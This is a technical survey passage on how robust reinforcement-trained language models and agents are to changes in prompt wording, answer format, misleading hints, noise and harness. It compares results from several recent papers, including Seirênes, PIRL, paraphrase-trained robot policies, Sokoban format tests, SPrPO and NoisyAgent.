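For each problem, Seirênes generates 24 solutions and two hints, while ordinary GRPO with the same group size generates eight solutions. Unlike the hints, the 16 extra solutions are long. In a timing test, generating the clean solutions for one training step took about 401 seconds, and generating the solutions for one hint per problem took about 406. Using two hints per problem would therefore roughly triple the time spent on solutions.

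Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation by retiring any problem that the model solves in every attempt, with and without hints. By step 206 of the Qwen3-4B run, they had retired 52% of the 6,853 problems, which they estimate saved about a third of the computation. When retested without hints, the model solved the retired problems 98.9% of the time.

The extra attempts alone might explain the higher accuracy, so the researchers ran three methods for 40 hours each on identical hardware: DAPO with eight solutions per problem, DAPO with 24, and Seirênes. Seirênes improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy, which suggests that 16 attempts with misleading hints taught the model more than 16 additional attempts without hints. The comparison used only AIME25, a competition with 30 problems, so it is weaker evidence than the averages over seven benchmarks.

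Another experiment tested whether the hints have to change during training. Qwen3-4B trained with hints written in advance by the original model, hints written in advance by Gemini 3 Flash, or the usual Seirênes hints. Both fixed sets helped, but accuracy levelled off lower than with the Seirênes hints.

The next table shows how often each kind of hint had a strong effect, meaning it lowered the average success rate in a training step by more than 5 points.

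| Source of the hints | Steps 1–103 | Steps 104–206 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, in advance | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in advance | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Model in training (Seirênes) | 18.4% | 20.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed hints lose their effect as the model learns to get past them. The second column fits this explanation, but Seirênes was already well ahead in the first. Its hints were newly written, and they also came from a model rewarded for misleading itself, while the fixed hints came from models without that training. Separating the two advantages would require a run in which the current model writes new hints at every step but never trains as the adversary.

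Accuracy also rose with the number of hints per problem. One hint was much better than none, two were better still, and four gave the highest accuracy. The researchers didn't train the four-hint version until it stopped improving, because that was too expensive.

### Other kinds of distraction

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen3-4B on distracting text that Gemini 3 Flash had written from separate instructions. The table shows how many accuracy points each model lost when this text was present.

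| Test | Before training | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (school arithmetic with irrelevant sentences) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb (exam questions in many subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA-Perturb (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

The loss fell by almost half on MMLU-Perturb and by less than 3 points on OpenBookQA-Perturb. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, mostly outside mathematics, so some of the resistance carried over to new subjects. Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems hurt performance as much as before.

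The comparison leaves out DAPO. The three other trained models in it learned from helpful hints, and on average they lost slightly more accuracy than the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have reduced the loss of accuracy, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from training on misleading hints.

Accuracy also rose on MATH-Perturb, from 73.9% to 79.1% on its harder half. That benchmark changes the mathematics of each problem, so it tests performance on new problems rather than prompt sensitivity.

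Hints written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the average accuracy of other models, from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test had no condition with harmless text of similar length, so part of the drop may come from having any extra text in the prompt.

### Misleading content and unfamiliar style

Resisting a false hint is a different skill from tolerating an unfamiliar prompt style. To ignore the advice to multiply by four, a model has to check a claim about the problem, while a request for double brackets requires it to follow an instruction about the answer. A model could become good at resisting false hints and still write `\boxed{C}` under every prompt.

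The table shows which changes each adversary can make.

| Kind of change | PIRL's adversary | Seirênes's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Small shifts in the embeddings, not necessarily real text | No |
| Position of the parts | No | No |
| Answer format | No | No |
| Added text | No | Misleading hints |

Neither adversary searches for a difficult layout or answer format. A model trained with PIRL can practise these only through the five ordinary templates, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test Seirênes on new templates or formats. Seirênes improved mathematical accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but that doesn't measure how much accuracy would change with the style of the prompt.

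The two skills could even conflict. Every hint in Seirênes comes from an adversary rewarded for causing failures, so the model may learn to disregard any text that accompanies a problem. That would hurt its performance when the text is a correct hint or an instruction to answer in one word. The clean problems in training don't prevent this, because they contain no added text. A developer could mix in helpful hints and varied format instructions, so that the model has to use or disregard added text based on its content.

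## Whether robustness extends to unseen wordings and formats

A developer can't train a model on every future prompt, so the value of varied training depends on how the model handles prompts it wasn't trained on. Suppose a model has been trained to answer the question about France only with a boxed letter. "Pick the right option" is a new wording if the letter still goes in a box. Asking for the letter inside double brackets is a new answer format. Removing the four options and asking for the name of the city restructures the question.

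If only the wording of the prompt is new, the same response that earned full reward in training still earns it. The other two changes require an ending that the model never practised, so they are harder tests of whether it follows the prompt.

### What overlap between training and test prompts guarantees

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a model's average reward can change when the mix of prompts changes. It depends on the total variation distance between the two mixes:

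$$\eta=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\bigl|P_{\text{test}}(\tau)-P_{\text{train}}(\tau)\bigr|$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the share of prompts that use template $\tau$. The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no template in common. For any fixed model,

$$\bigl|\bar R_{\text{test}}-\bar R_{\text{train}}\bigr|\le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\eta$$

Switching from one mix to the other changes the template for a share $\eta$ of the prompts, and each change can alter that prompt's reward by at most the full range of the reward.

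Suppose training uses five templates equally often, and the model answers 80% of questions correctly. Users choose those five templates 70% of the time, again equally often, and a sixth template 30% of the time. The total variation distance between the training and user mixes is 0.3, so accuracy can shift by at most 30 points, which guarantees at least 50%. For this mix, a direct calculation gives a better guarantee of 0.7 × 80% = 56%, even if the model fails every question in the sixth template.

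The bound is weak when the two mixes barely overlap. If every user writes a prompt that isn't in the pool, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this for a finite pool tested against a continuous range of prompts. Total variation treats two prompts as either the same or different, so "Select the best answer" is as far from "Choose the best answer" as it is from a request in another language. If users' prompts match none in the pool exactly, the bound is no tighter for a pool of 1,000 prompts than for a pool of five.

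No general bound based on this distance alone could be tighter, because the box-only model, which fails every prompt that asks for an unseen format, loses exactly as much as the bound allows. A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about which prompts the model treats alike. For example, if a developer knew that accuracy depended only on the answer format, she could compare how often each format appears instead of how often each exact prompt appears, and the overlap would be much larger.

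A consistency objective doesn't guarantee that assumption. Tang and colleagues show that if a model's answers under two templates differ by an average divergence of $\varepsilon$, its rewards differ on average by at most the reward range times $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With a divergence of 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 10 percentage points. But the result covers only templates in the training pool. A model that is wrong under every template also satisfies both bounds perfectly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness extends to new prompts.

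### A stress test with up to fifteen templates

Tang and colleagues test robustness by putting each question in a template drawn from a pool of up to 15 with the same meaning. Their main comparison covers four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained with GRPO on one template, one trained with GRPO on five templates, and one trained with PIRL, which adds a new reward and an adversary to the five templates. They trained separate models for exam questions, medical images and documents. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from the training template to the stress test.

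| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO, one template | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (school mathematics and science) | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | +1.2 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | +1.6 | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | −0.6 | −6.7 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
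| GMAI-MMBench (general medicine) | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | +0.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The original model scored the same on average with the test templates as with the training template, so the test templates were not simply worse. After GRPO with one template, the model scored 2.9 points lower with the test templates. Training on five templates removed more than half of this gap, and PIRL removed nearly all of it.

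PIRL's advantage over five-template GRPO is less certain. It exceeds the researchers' 1.5-point threshold only on VQA-RAD and PathVQA. Its 1.1-point gain in physics is about five questions out of 451.

On GMAI-MMBench, the stress test lowered PIRL's accuracy from 44.8% to 42.1% and five-template GRPO's from 42.2% to 40.9%. PIRL lost about twice as much but still scored higher because it started higher. A small drop can simply reflect a lower starting accuracy, so a tester should look at accuracy on the new prompts as well as the change.

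The effect was weaker on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The mean change was −1.3 points for single-template GRPO, −0.9 for five-template GRPO and −0.5 for PIRL, while the original model gained 0.3. In the stress test on GMAI-MMBench, PIRL's accuracy was 43.6%, lower than five-template GRPO (44.9%) and the original model (46.2%).

Tang and colleagues don't list the 15 test templates or say how many were absent from training, so it is unclear how much of this counts as robustness to unseen prompts. Between ten and 15 of the templates could be new, depending on how many of the five training templates are in the test pool. If only ten are new, five-template GRPO lost nothing on the familiar ones, and the test drew all 15 equally often, then its average loss of 1.1 points would mean a loss of about 1.7 on the new ones. They also don't say whether any test template required a new answer format.

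Another experiment varied the number of templates in the test. Single-template GRPO scored 49.5% on the exam questions with one template and 47.7% with five or more. Five-template GRPO stayed at 49.5%, and PIRL at 51.1%. On exam questions from outside the training distribution, PIRL's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.2% as the number of templates grew to ten.

The average drop in score could level off after five templates even if GRPO handled the later ones no better. If the first template is the training template and scores fall by the same amount on every other one, the average drop across $N$ templates is that amount times $(N-1)/N$. An average drop of 1.8 points at five templates implies a drop of 2.25 points on each new template, and the average at 15 would be only 2.1 points.

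These scores also conflict with the main comparison, where single-template GRPO scored 54.9% and 70.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the two exam benchmarks closest to the training data. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it also scored above 49.5% on both, so no average of these scores could be 49.5%. The direction of the change may hold, but the paper does not explain the difference in levels.

### Robot instructions withheld from training

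Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test by keeping one set of wordings out of training. Their paper, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studies vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. The main experiment used OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters that writes no chain of reasoning. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction, so it is an extreme case of single-template training.

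The researchers trained OpenVLA further on the same demonstrations, replacing the original instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control model got the same amount of extra training with the original instructions. The table gives success rates over 250 attempts.

| Further training | Original instructions | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
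| Original instructions (control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training on paraphrases raised success on the withheld wordings by 27 points over the control, so the benefit came from the paraphrases rather than from extra training. A second pair of training runs gave nearly the same result. Success on the original instructions fell slightly in both versions, but chance could explain the drops. Li and colleagues also added a consistency loss, but this gave no measurable benefit beyond that of the paraphrases.

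The withheld paraphrases were in a different style, with polite phrases and filler at the start, but they were also easier. Even the policy with no further training did 10 points better on them than on the paraphrases in the pool.

Typos and unusual capitalization are a harder test, because the training paraphrases contained neither. They lowered the original policy's score by 28.8 points and the paraphrase-trained policy's by 6.8. Some of these test instructions also changed the wording, so the improvement is not only in handling typos and capitalization. The 6.8-point drop was the trained policy's largest across the five paraphrase types tested, though it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

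A policy could also become robust to rewording by ignoring its instructions. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene. A policy that inferred the task from the image alone would still have completed the original task. After training on paraphrases, the trained policy did so only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before training. About 97% of its success still depended on the instruction.

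The same check showed that the robustness of OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger policy built on the same model, could be misleading. In one set of tasks, paraphrasing made little difference only because the policy hardly needed the instruction. The scene revealed which object to fetch, and the policy fetched it 96% of the time even when the instruction named the wrong one.

Without knowing which type each paraphrase was, one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases in the evaluation changed the task. Without these 78, every reported loss from paraphrasing stayed within its original margin of error. However, language models from one vendor wrote and checked all the paraphrases, including the withheld ones. PAFT's test prompts had the same limitation, so neither study shows how a model would do with prompts that people wrote.

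The robot also had only ten tasks to choose from. Each withheld paraphrase described a task it had already practised, so it only had to recognise a familiar task in unfamiliar words. That skill is useful, but it is more limited than following an instruction to do something new, such as answering in a format that never appeared in training.

### Transfer from a single training template

Some models handle new templates fairly well without training on varied ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, tested this with MIFO, which alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on hard problems. During the supervised stages, MIFO freezes the weights that reinforcement learning changed most. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one long template that asks for "Thought" and "Solution"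 sections.

MIFO was then tested with three other prompts. The Prime template asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and the third prompt has no template. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro for MIFO and three competing methods that also combine supervised and reinforcement learning.

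| Test template | MIFO | SRFT | LUFFY | ReLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training template | 54.3% | 54.1% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Prime | 51.1% | 50.1% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen | 45.3% | 44.3% | 42.7% | 43.7% |
| None | 41.4% | 40.6% | 38.0% | 37.6% |

Yuan and colleagues call MIFO "template-robust" because it has the highest average under every template. This shows that its ranking is stable, but its accuracy can still fall about as much as its rivals' when the template changes. Without a template, MIFO lost 12.9 points, compared with 11.7 for LUFFY, 13.0 for ReLIFT and 13.5 for SRFT. Under the Prime template, MIFO lost 3.2 points, while ReLIFT lost only 0.6.

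Much of the loss without a template comes from MMLU-Pro, where MIFO's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 22.9%. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the bare question doesn't specify how to mark the chosen answer, so some of these failures may be answers that the scoring program couldn't find. On the five mathematics benchmarks, MIFO averaged 54.2% with the training template, 51.3% with Prime, 45.2% with Qwen and 45.1% with no template. Removing the template therefore lowered the mathematics average by about 9 points, as did switching to the Qwen template.

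The loss was smallest with Prime, which, like the training template, separates the reasoning from the answer. This fits the idea that transfer weakens as prompts become less like the training template, though Prime may just be a better prompt for these models. The original model's scores under all the templates would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best in Liu and colleagues' tests when given only the question, scoring 38.2%. After MIFO's training, the bare question no longer had that advantage. The two studies used different benchmarks and sampling settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the 38.2% suggests that training may not explain the whole gap between the 19.3% that Yuan and colleagues report for the original model in their main test and MIFO's 41.4% without a template.

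Transfer can also look like prompt robustness when the trained model never receives the prompt in question. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker, a model that chooses which retrieved documents a second language model, the reader, will use to answer a question. The quality of the reader's answer determines the reranker's reward. They report that the trained reranker also helps readers it wasn't trained with, including GPT-4o.

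The reranker scores each document against the user's question, and only the reader sees the instruction on how to answer, so changing the reader's template does not change the reranker's input. Good results under a new template would mean that the chosen documents are still useful, but would not show how well a trained reasoning model follows an unfamiliar instruction.

### New answer formats

Training on one answer format sometimes improves accuracy on another. In the medical experiments by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, supervised training on short answers also raised multiple-choice accuracy. The starting model scored only 13.4% on multiple choice, possibly because it often failed to give a readable choice, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish with a clear answer of any kind. But supervised training on ranked lists left the model almost unable to give short answers.

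Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked at how this failure arises and how to prevent it. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. The tests gave the moves new names:

| Test | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
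| Letters | A | B | C | D |
| Mixed symbols | * | & | 1 | M |

The puzzle and the correct move are the same in every version. Only the symbol the model must write changes, so this tests how the model handles new answer formats.

During supervised training with the fixed names, success with the new ones rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. At first the models mostly followed the instruction to answer in the requested symbols, but further training on the fixed names made them lose this ability.

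To test whether the models had also stopped solving the puzzles, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only up, down, left and right. The models succeeded about as often as they did on ordinary training prompts, so they were choosing good moves but writing them in the old words regardless of the prompt. A developer could run the same check on the question about France by asking for double brackets and scoring the response with the pattern for a box. A high score would mean that the model had chosen Paris and ignored the format instruction.

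To fix this, the program drew four random words for each training example, assigned them to the four moves and stated the assignment in the prompt. The model could then no longer succeed with a fixed vocabulary and had to look up each word in the prompt. Success with the unseen symbols improved markedly, while performance on the original prompts stayed high. Scores in the fake environments collapsed, as expected when a model stops using the old words.

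This result shows more clearly than the tests of new wording whether a model has learned to read instructions or has only covered more styles in training. A robot that hears a polite version of a familiar request can succeed by matching it to the nearest request in its training. A Sokoban model that has practised with random words can't use such matching to work out that 3 means left in the current prompt, so it has to take the meaning from the prompt itself.

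The researchers ran a similar experiment on General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the tests. Training with several other values, such as 8 or 9 for all three cards, again helped with unseen values. But a new card value changes the calculation, so the experiment tests whether the model uses the rules in the prompt to solve a new problem, rather than prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

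Lin and colleagues argue that a model learns to use the parts of a prompt that vary and treats the fixed parts as irrelevant. If so, random action words teach the model to read the list of action words, but not necessarily to read instructions that stayed the same throughout training. It might still miss a request to put the move in brackets. The same limit would apply to the box in PrAg-PO's templates, which never varied.

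In the basic Sokoban experiment, the researchers trained models to output a move with no reasoning. They also trained models on chains of reasoning, which improved results on harder puzzles, such as larger grids with two boxes. Combining reasoning examples with varied prompts made models robust to both new instructions and harder tasks, and matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on these two games. This comparison is weaker evidence for supervised training than it seems, because the examples came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers sampled 16 of its responses to each question and kept the correct ones.

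*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) provided earlier evidence that the number of different instructions matters more than practice with each one. It used string rewriting, a simple symbolic task in which the instruction states a rule for changing a string of characters, so the researchers could vary the instructions and the strings independently. Models began to follow unseen rules once training included enough different ones, even with few examples of each. The rules also had to differ in meaning, so many near-duplicates were not enough.

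The same work found that an uneven distribution of instructions could affect generalization, but that a diverse enough set protected against this. NVIDIA gave 25% of examples the canonical prompt, which may do little harm because the pool has 1,000 other prompts. However, those prompts contain only ten answer formats, and learning to follow a new format may depend more on the number of formats than on the number of prompts.

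A developer could test this by training a reasoning model on nine of NVIDIA's formats and testing it on the tenth, then repeating the experiment with a different format held out. If the model wrote `((C))` when asked, without having trained on double brackets, it would have learned more than the nine formats. The developer should also test the original model, since it may have been able to follow the instruction before training.

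### Restructured questions

Changing the structure of the question departs furthest from training. Tang and colleagues ran a second test that altered each input in several ways. Changes to the text included rephrasing the question, adding irrelevant sentences, shuffling or adding answer options, and converting multiple-choice questions to free-form ones or the reverse. Other changes cropped, rotated or recoloured the image. The table gives the change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five of the seven benchmarks.

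| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO, one template | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | +0.4 | −3.6 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| MathVista | −47.0 | −48.5 | −48.7 | −47.2 |
| VQA-RAD | +1.4 | −12.1 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| PathVQA | −2.6 | −5.8 | −3.7 | −3.1 |
| DocVQA | −20.7 | −22.8 | −21.2 | −20.5 |

When MathVista's multiple-choice questions became free-form, every version lost 47 to 49 points and ended between 21% and 22%. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about as much. The original models lost as much as the trained ones, so single-template reinforcement learning can't be the cause. Neither training on five templates nor PIRL reduced the loss.

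Removing the options prevents guessing, but that explains only part of the fall. If every question had four options and the original model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its score of 68.4% would mean that it knew about 58% of the answers, so losing the lucky guesses would lower its score by about 10 points. The options also let a model that can calculate check its result against them and correct a mistake.

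Some questions may have lost information that the model needed. For example, "Which of these cities is furthest north?" can't be answered without its options. Tang and colleagues warn that their changes can alter a task's difficulty and occasionally its answer. They attribute the loss of about 20 points on DocVQA to altering the task, not rewording it. Neither collapse therefore measures prompt sensitivity alone.

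VQA-RAD is more informative because the original model maintained its accuracy on the altered test and the trained models did not. Training had raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 64.7% to between 71% and 74%. On the altered test, the original model scored 66.1%, PIRL 65.3%, five-template GRPO 61.9% and single-template GRPO 61.4%. PIRL kept more of its accuracy than the other trained models, but none kept its advantage over the original. With Qwen3-VL-8B, only PIRL stayed ahead of the original model, by 71.2% to 69.0%. The test combines text and image changes in one score, so we can't tell how much of the lost gain had depended on the form of the question and how much on the appearance of the image.

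## Whether trained behaviour carries over from chat to agent tasks

Using a model as an agent changes nearly everything around the question, while a new answer format changes only one part of the prompt. An agent combines a language model with a harness (also called a scaffold). *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines a harness as the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that support the model's interaction with an environment.

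In a chat, a user might ask for a file cabinet under $200 and get a single answer. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave requests like this to agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each prompt contains the request, the agent's recent actions and their results, the current page and the available actions. The agent writes one action, such as a search, and the shop returns a new page. The harness then builds the next prompt, and the cycle runs up to 15 times.

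An agent's early actions become part of its later prompts. If a small change in wording leads to a different first search, every page the agent reads afterwards may differ too. An agent with a 1% chance of making a mistake it can't undo at each step would complete 86% of 15-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. If a reworded system prompt raised that chance to 2%, success on the 50-step tasks would fall to 36%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, which makes the loss smaller.

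Aissi and colleagues found that early text-environment agents came to depend on their training prompt. Current agents also respond to small prompt changes, though the effects vary. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tested one agent with and without a short instruction to stop and report difficulties. The instruction raised mean scores in ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze but made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Because the instruction adds advice rather than rewording the prompt, this isn't a strict test of prompt sensitivity.

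### Random noise inside the model

Wang and colleagues wanted agents that keep working when a developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Their method, Stable Perturbation-Robust Policy Optimization (SPrPO), adds random noise during reinforcement learning. SPrPO leaves the prompt unchanged and applies the noise deeper in the model than PIRL, whose adversary altered the instruction's embeddings.

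Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's representation separately through thousands of intermediate values called channels. SPrPO multiplies each channel by $1+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with a mean of zero. The standard deviation of the noise in channel $c$ is

$$\sigma_c=\rho\,\hat m\,\hat S_c^{-\alpha/2}$$

Here $\rho$ sets the overall scale, $\hat m$ estimates how much the model is currently improving, and $\hat S_c$ is the squared gradient of the training objective with respect to the noise in that channel. With $\alpha=1$, the value used in the main experiments, a channel with twice the gradient gets half the noise.

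The method protects sensitive channels because an update that helps on average can still do harm under many particular draws of the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that an update helps with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$m\ge\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,v}$$

where $m$ is a lower bound on the expected improvement and $v$ an upper bound on its variance across draws. For a probability of 90%, $m$ must be at least three times $\sqrt v$. Less noise in sensitive channels lowers the variance, which makes the condition easier to meet. The working algorithm replaces these quantities with estimates from gradients, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a real training run will improve steadily.

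The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks of up to 50 steps. They switched off written reasoning, which cut training from about seven days to two, so these agents are not reasoning models. The table compares success rates after ordinary reinforcement learning and after SPrPO, averaged over three seeds.

| Change to the trained model | WebShop, ordinary | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
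|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Random noise in the channels ($\sigma=0.2$) | 18.7% | 30.1% | 65.0% | 75.9% |
| 20% of channels removed | 2.3% | 12.4% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2% | 55.7% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.6% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 48.1% |

SPrPO helped in most conditions, but not when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. Without adjusting the noise for each channel, SPrPO scored 48.8% on WebShop with the unaltered model, about 11 points lower than the full method. Adding noise directly to the weights, or randomly dropping channels during training, made training collapse. SPrPO's training steps took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as ordinary ones.

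None of these tests changes the prompt. The only changed inputs are ALFWorld's 134 out-of-distribution tasks, which the agents met in the same prompt structure as the familiar ones:

| Training | Familiar tasks | Out-of-distribution tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 86.1% | 3.0 points |
| Equal noise in every channel | 89.3% | 88.8% | 0.5 |
| SPrPO | 94.1% | 89.6% | 4.5 |

The agent trained with SPrPO solved four or five more out-of-distribution tasks than the agent given ordinary training, and one more than the agent trained with equal noise. But its lead over ordinary training was larger on familiar tasks, so its performance dropped more between familiar and out-of-distribution tasks. SPrPO made the agent better at household tasks in general, but there is no sign in the results that it made the agent less sensitive to changed inputs.

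### Noise in requests and tool results

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a method that changes what the agent reads without changing the underlying task. It uses a second language model to make simulated users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. It also replaces some tool results with errors, truncated text, misleading information or unnecessary detail.

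Training begins without noise. The model generates 64 rollouts per task, and the program gradually adds noise to at most half of them. As in Seirênes, the program computes advantages separately for the clean and noisy rollouts. Once a kind of noise lowers the success rate by less than 5 points, the program makes it more frequent and more severe.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, then tested them on six kinds of customer-service and everyday tasks, including airline bookings and food delivery. The next table shows the average success rate across the six. Ordinary training here means GSPO, the GRPO variant that NoisyAgent builds on.

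| Model | Training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on both kinds of test but barely changed the proportional loss. NoisyAgent reduced that loss by more than a third and scored slightly higher on the clean tests.

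An ablation on the food-delivery tasks with Qwen3-8B shows how the noise has to be added:

| Version | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Training without noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every rollout | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Mixed rollouts, fixed level of noise | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rollouts, rising noise (full method) | 22.3% | 21.5% |

The model learned almost nothing when every rollout contained noise. Keeping half the rollouts clean produced most of the improvement, and the gradual schedule added about a point.

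In noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter NoisyAgent model made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote about twice as much text outside its reasoning.

The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which some of the same researchers helped create and which also divides noise into user noise and tool noise, so they show that the agent can handle new examples of fairly familiar kinds of noise. Only some of this noise is a change of prompt style. Extra detail in a request doesn't change the task, but a failed tool or an ambiguous request makes it harder, and the scores combine all of these.

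Faulty tools can also corrupt the reward. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a 560-billion-parameter model, warns that if the databases behind the tools in an artificially generated environment become inconsistent, a correct series of tool calls can fail, and training then penalizes those correct calls.

### Training on several tool formats and harnesses

Harnesses differ in how they describe tools, how the model must write a tool call and how they return the result. One might require tool calls in JSON, a common data format, while another requires XML-style tags. Multi-line code is awkward to write in JSON because the model has to add characters to mark each line break and quotation mark.

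*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of a coding model trained on different numbers of tool templates, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose with the number of templates.

This experiment changed only the variety of templates, a kind of comparison missing from NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Nano. The Qwen team concludes that varied templates help a model generalize to new tool formats. However, the experiment measured how many bugs the model fixed, and a higher score under one format doesn't show that scores vary less between formats.

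Learning to use a harness also takes more than learning its format. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team trained models on recorded sessions from one harness and tested them in others. Training on more sessions improved results in the same harness, but little of the gain carried over to the others. Models trained on sessions from OpenHands, a harness highly specialized for software tasks, did poorly in the SWE-Agent harness. Training on SWE-Agent sessions transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

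The training method may affect this transfer. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared supervised and reinforcement training for agents that build machine-learning models. Reinforcement training used a single harness, ReAct, but the resulting agents also worked in others. In MLE-Agent, one of these other harnesses, the 30-billion-parameter version produced a valid submission 83.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the supervised version. The reinforcement-trained models beat the original models in every combination of harness and benchmark tested.

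Both experiments suggest that training a model to imitate sessions from one harness can make it depend on that harness. They don't show that reinforcement learning generally avoids this problem, and it didn't in Taveekitworachai and colleagues' medical experiments.

Developers also test finished models in several harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one checkpoint performed well across harnesses on the same tasks and with the same sampling settings, and calls this consistent with the model's varied training data. As with Nemotron 3 Nano, results from a single checkpoint can't show that the variety was the cause.

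### Unfamiliar formats and behaviour tied to one situation

When an agent fails in a new harness, it may have misread the format or written a valid action that was a bad choice. The Qwen team tested formatting separately by checking whether models wrote correctly formatted tool calls for five harnesses. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Harness 4 | Harness 5 |
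|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0% | 14.0% | 41.8% | 29.8% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.0% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 87.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 98.0% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

GLM-4.7 never produced a correct call for the fifth harness, yet it fixed 70% to 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with three other harnesses. The model could clearly program, so it failed because of the format. Large models can make similar mistakes even in OpenHands, a widely used harness. *Orchard* (2026), a project on training coding agents, had to discard some of the sessions it collected from Qwen3.5-397B because the model had called tools that OpenHands doesn't define.

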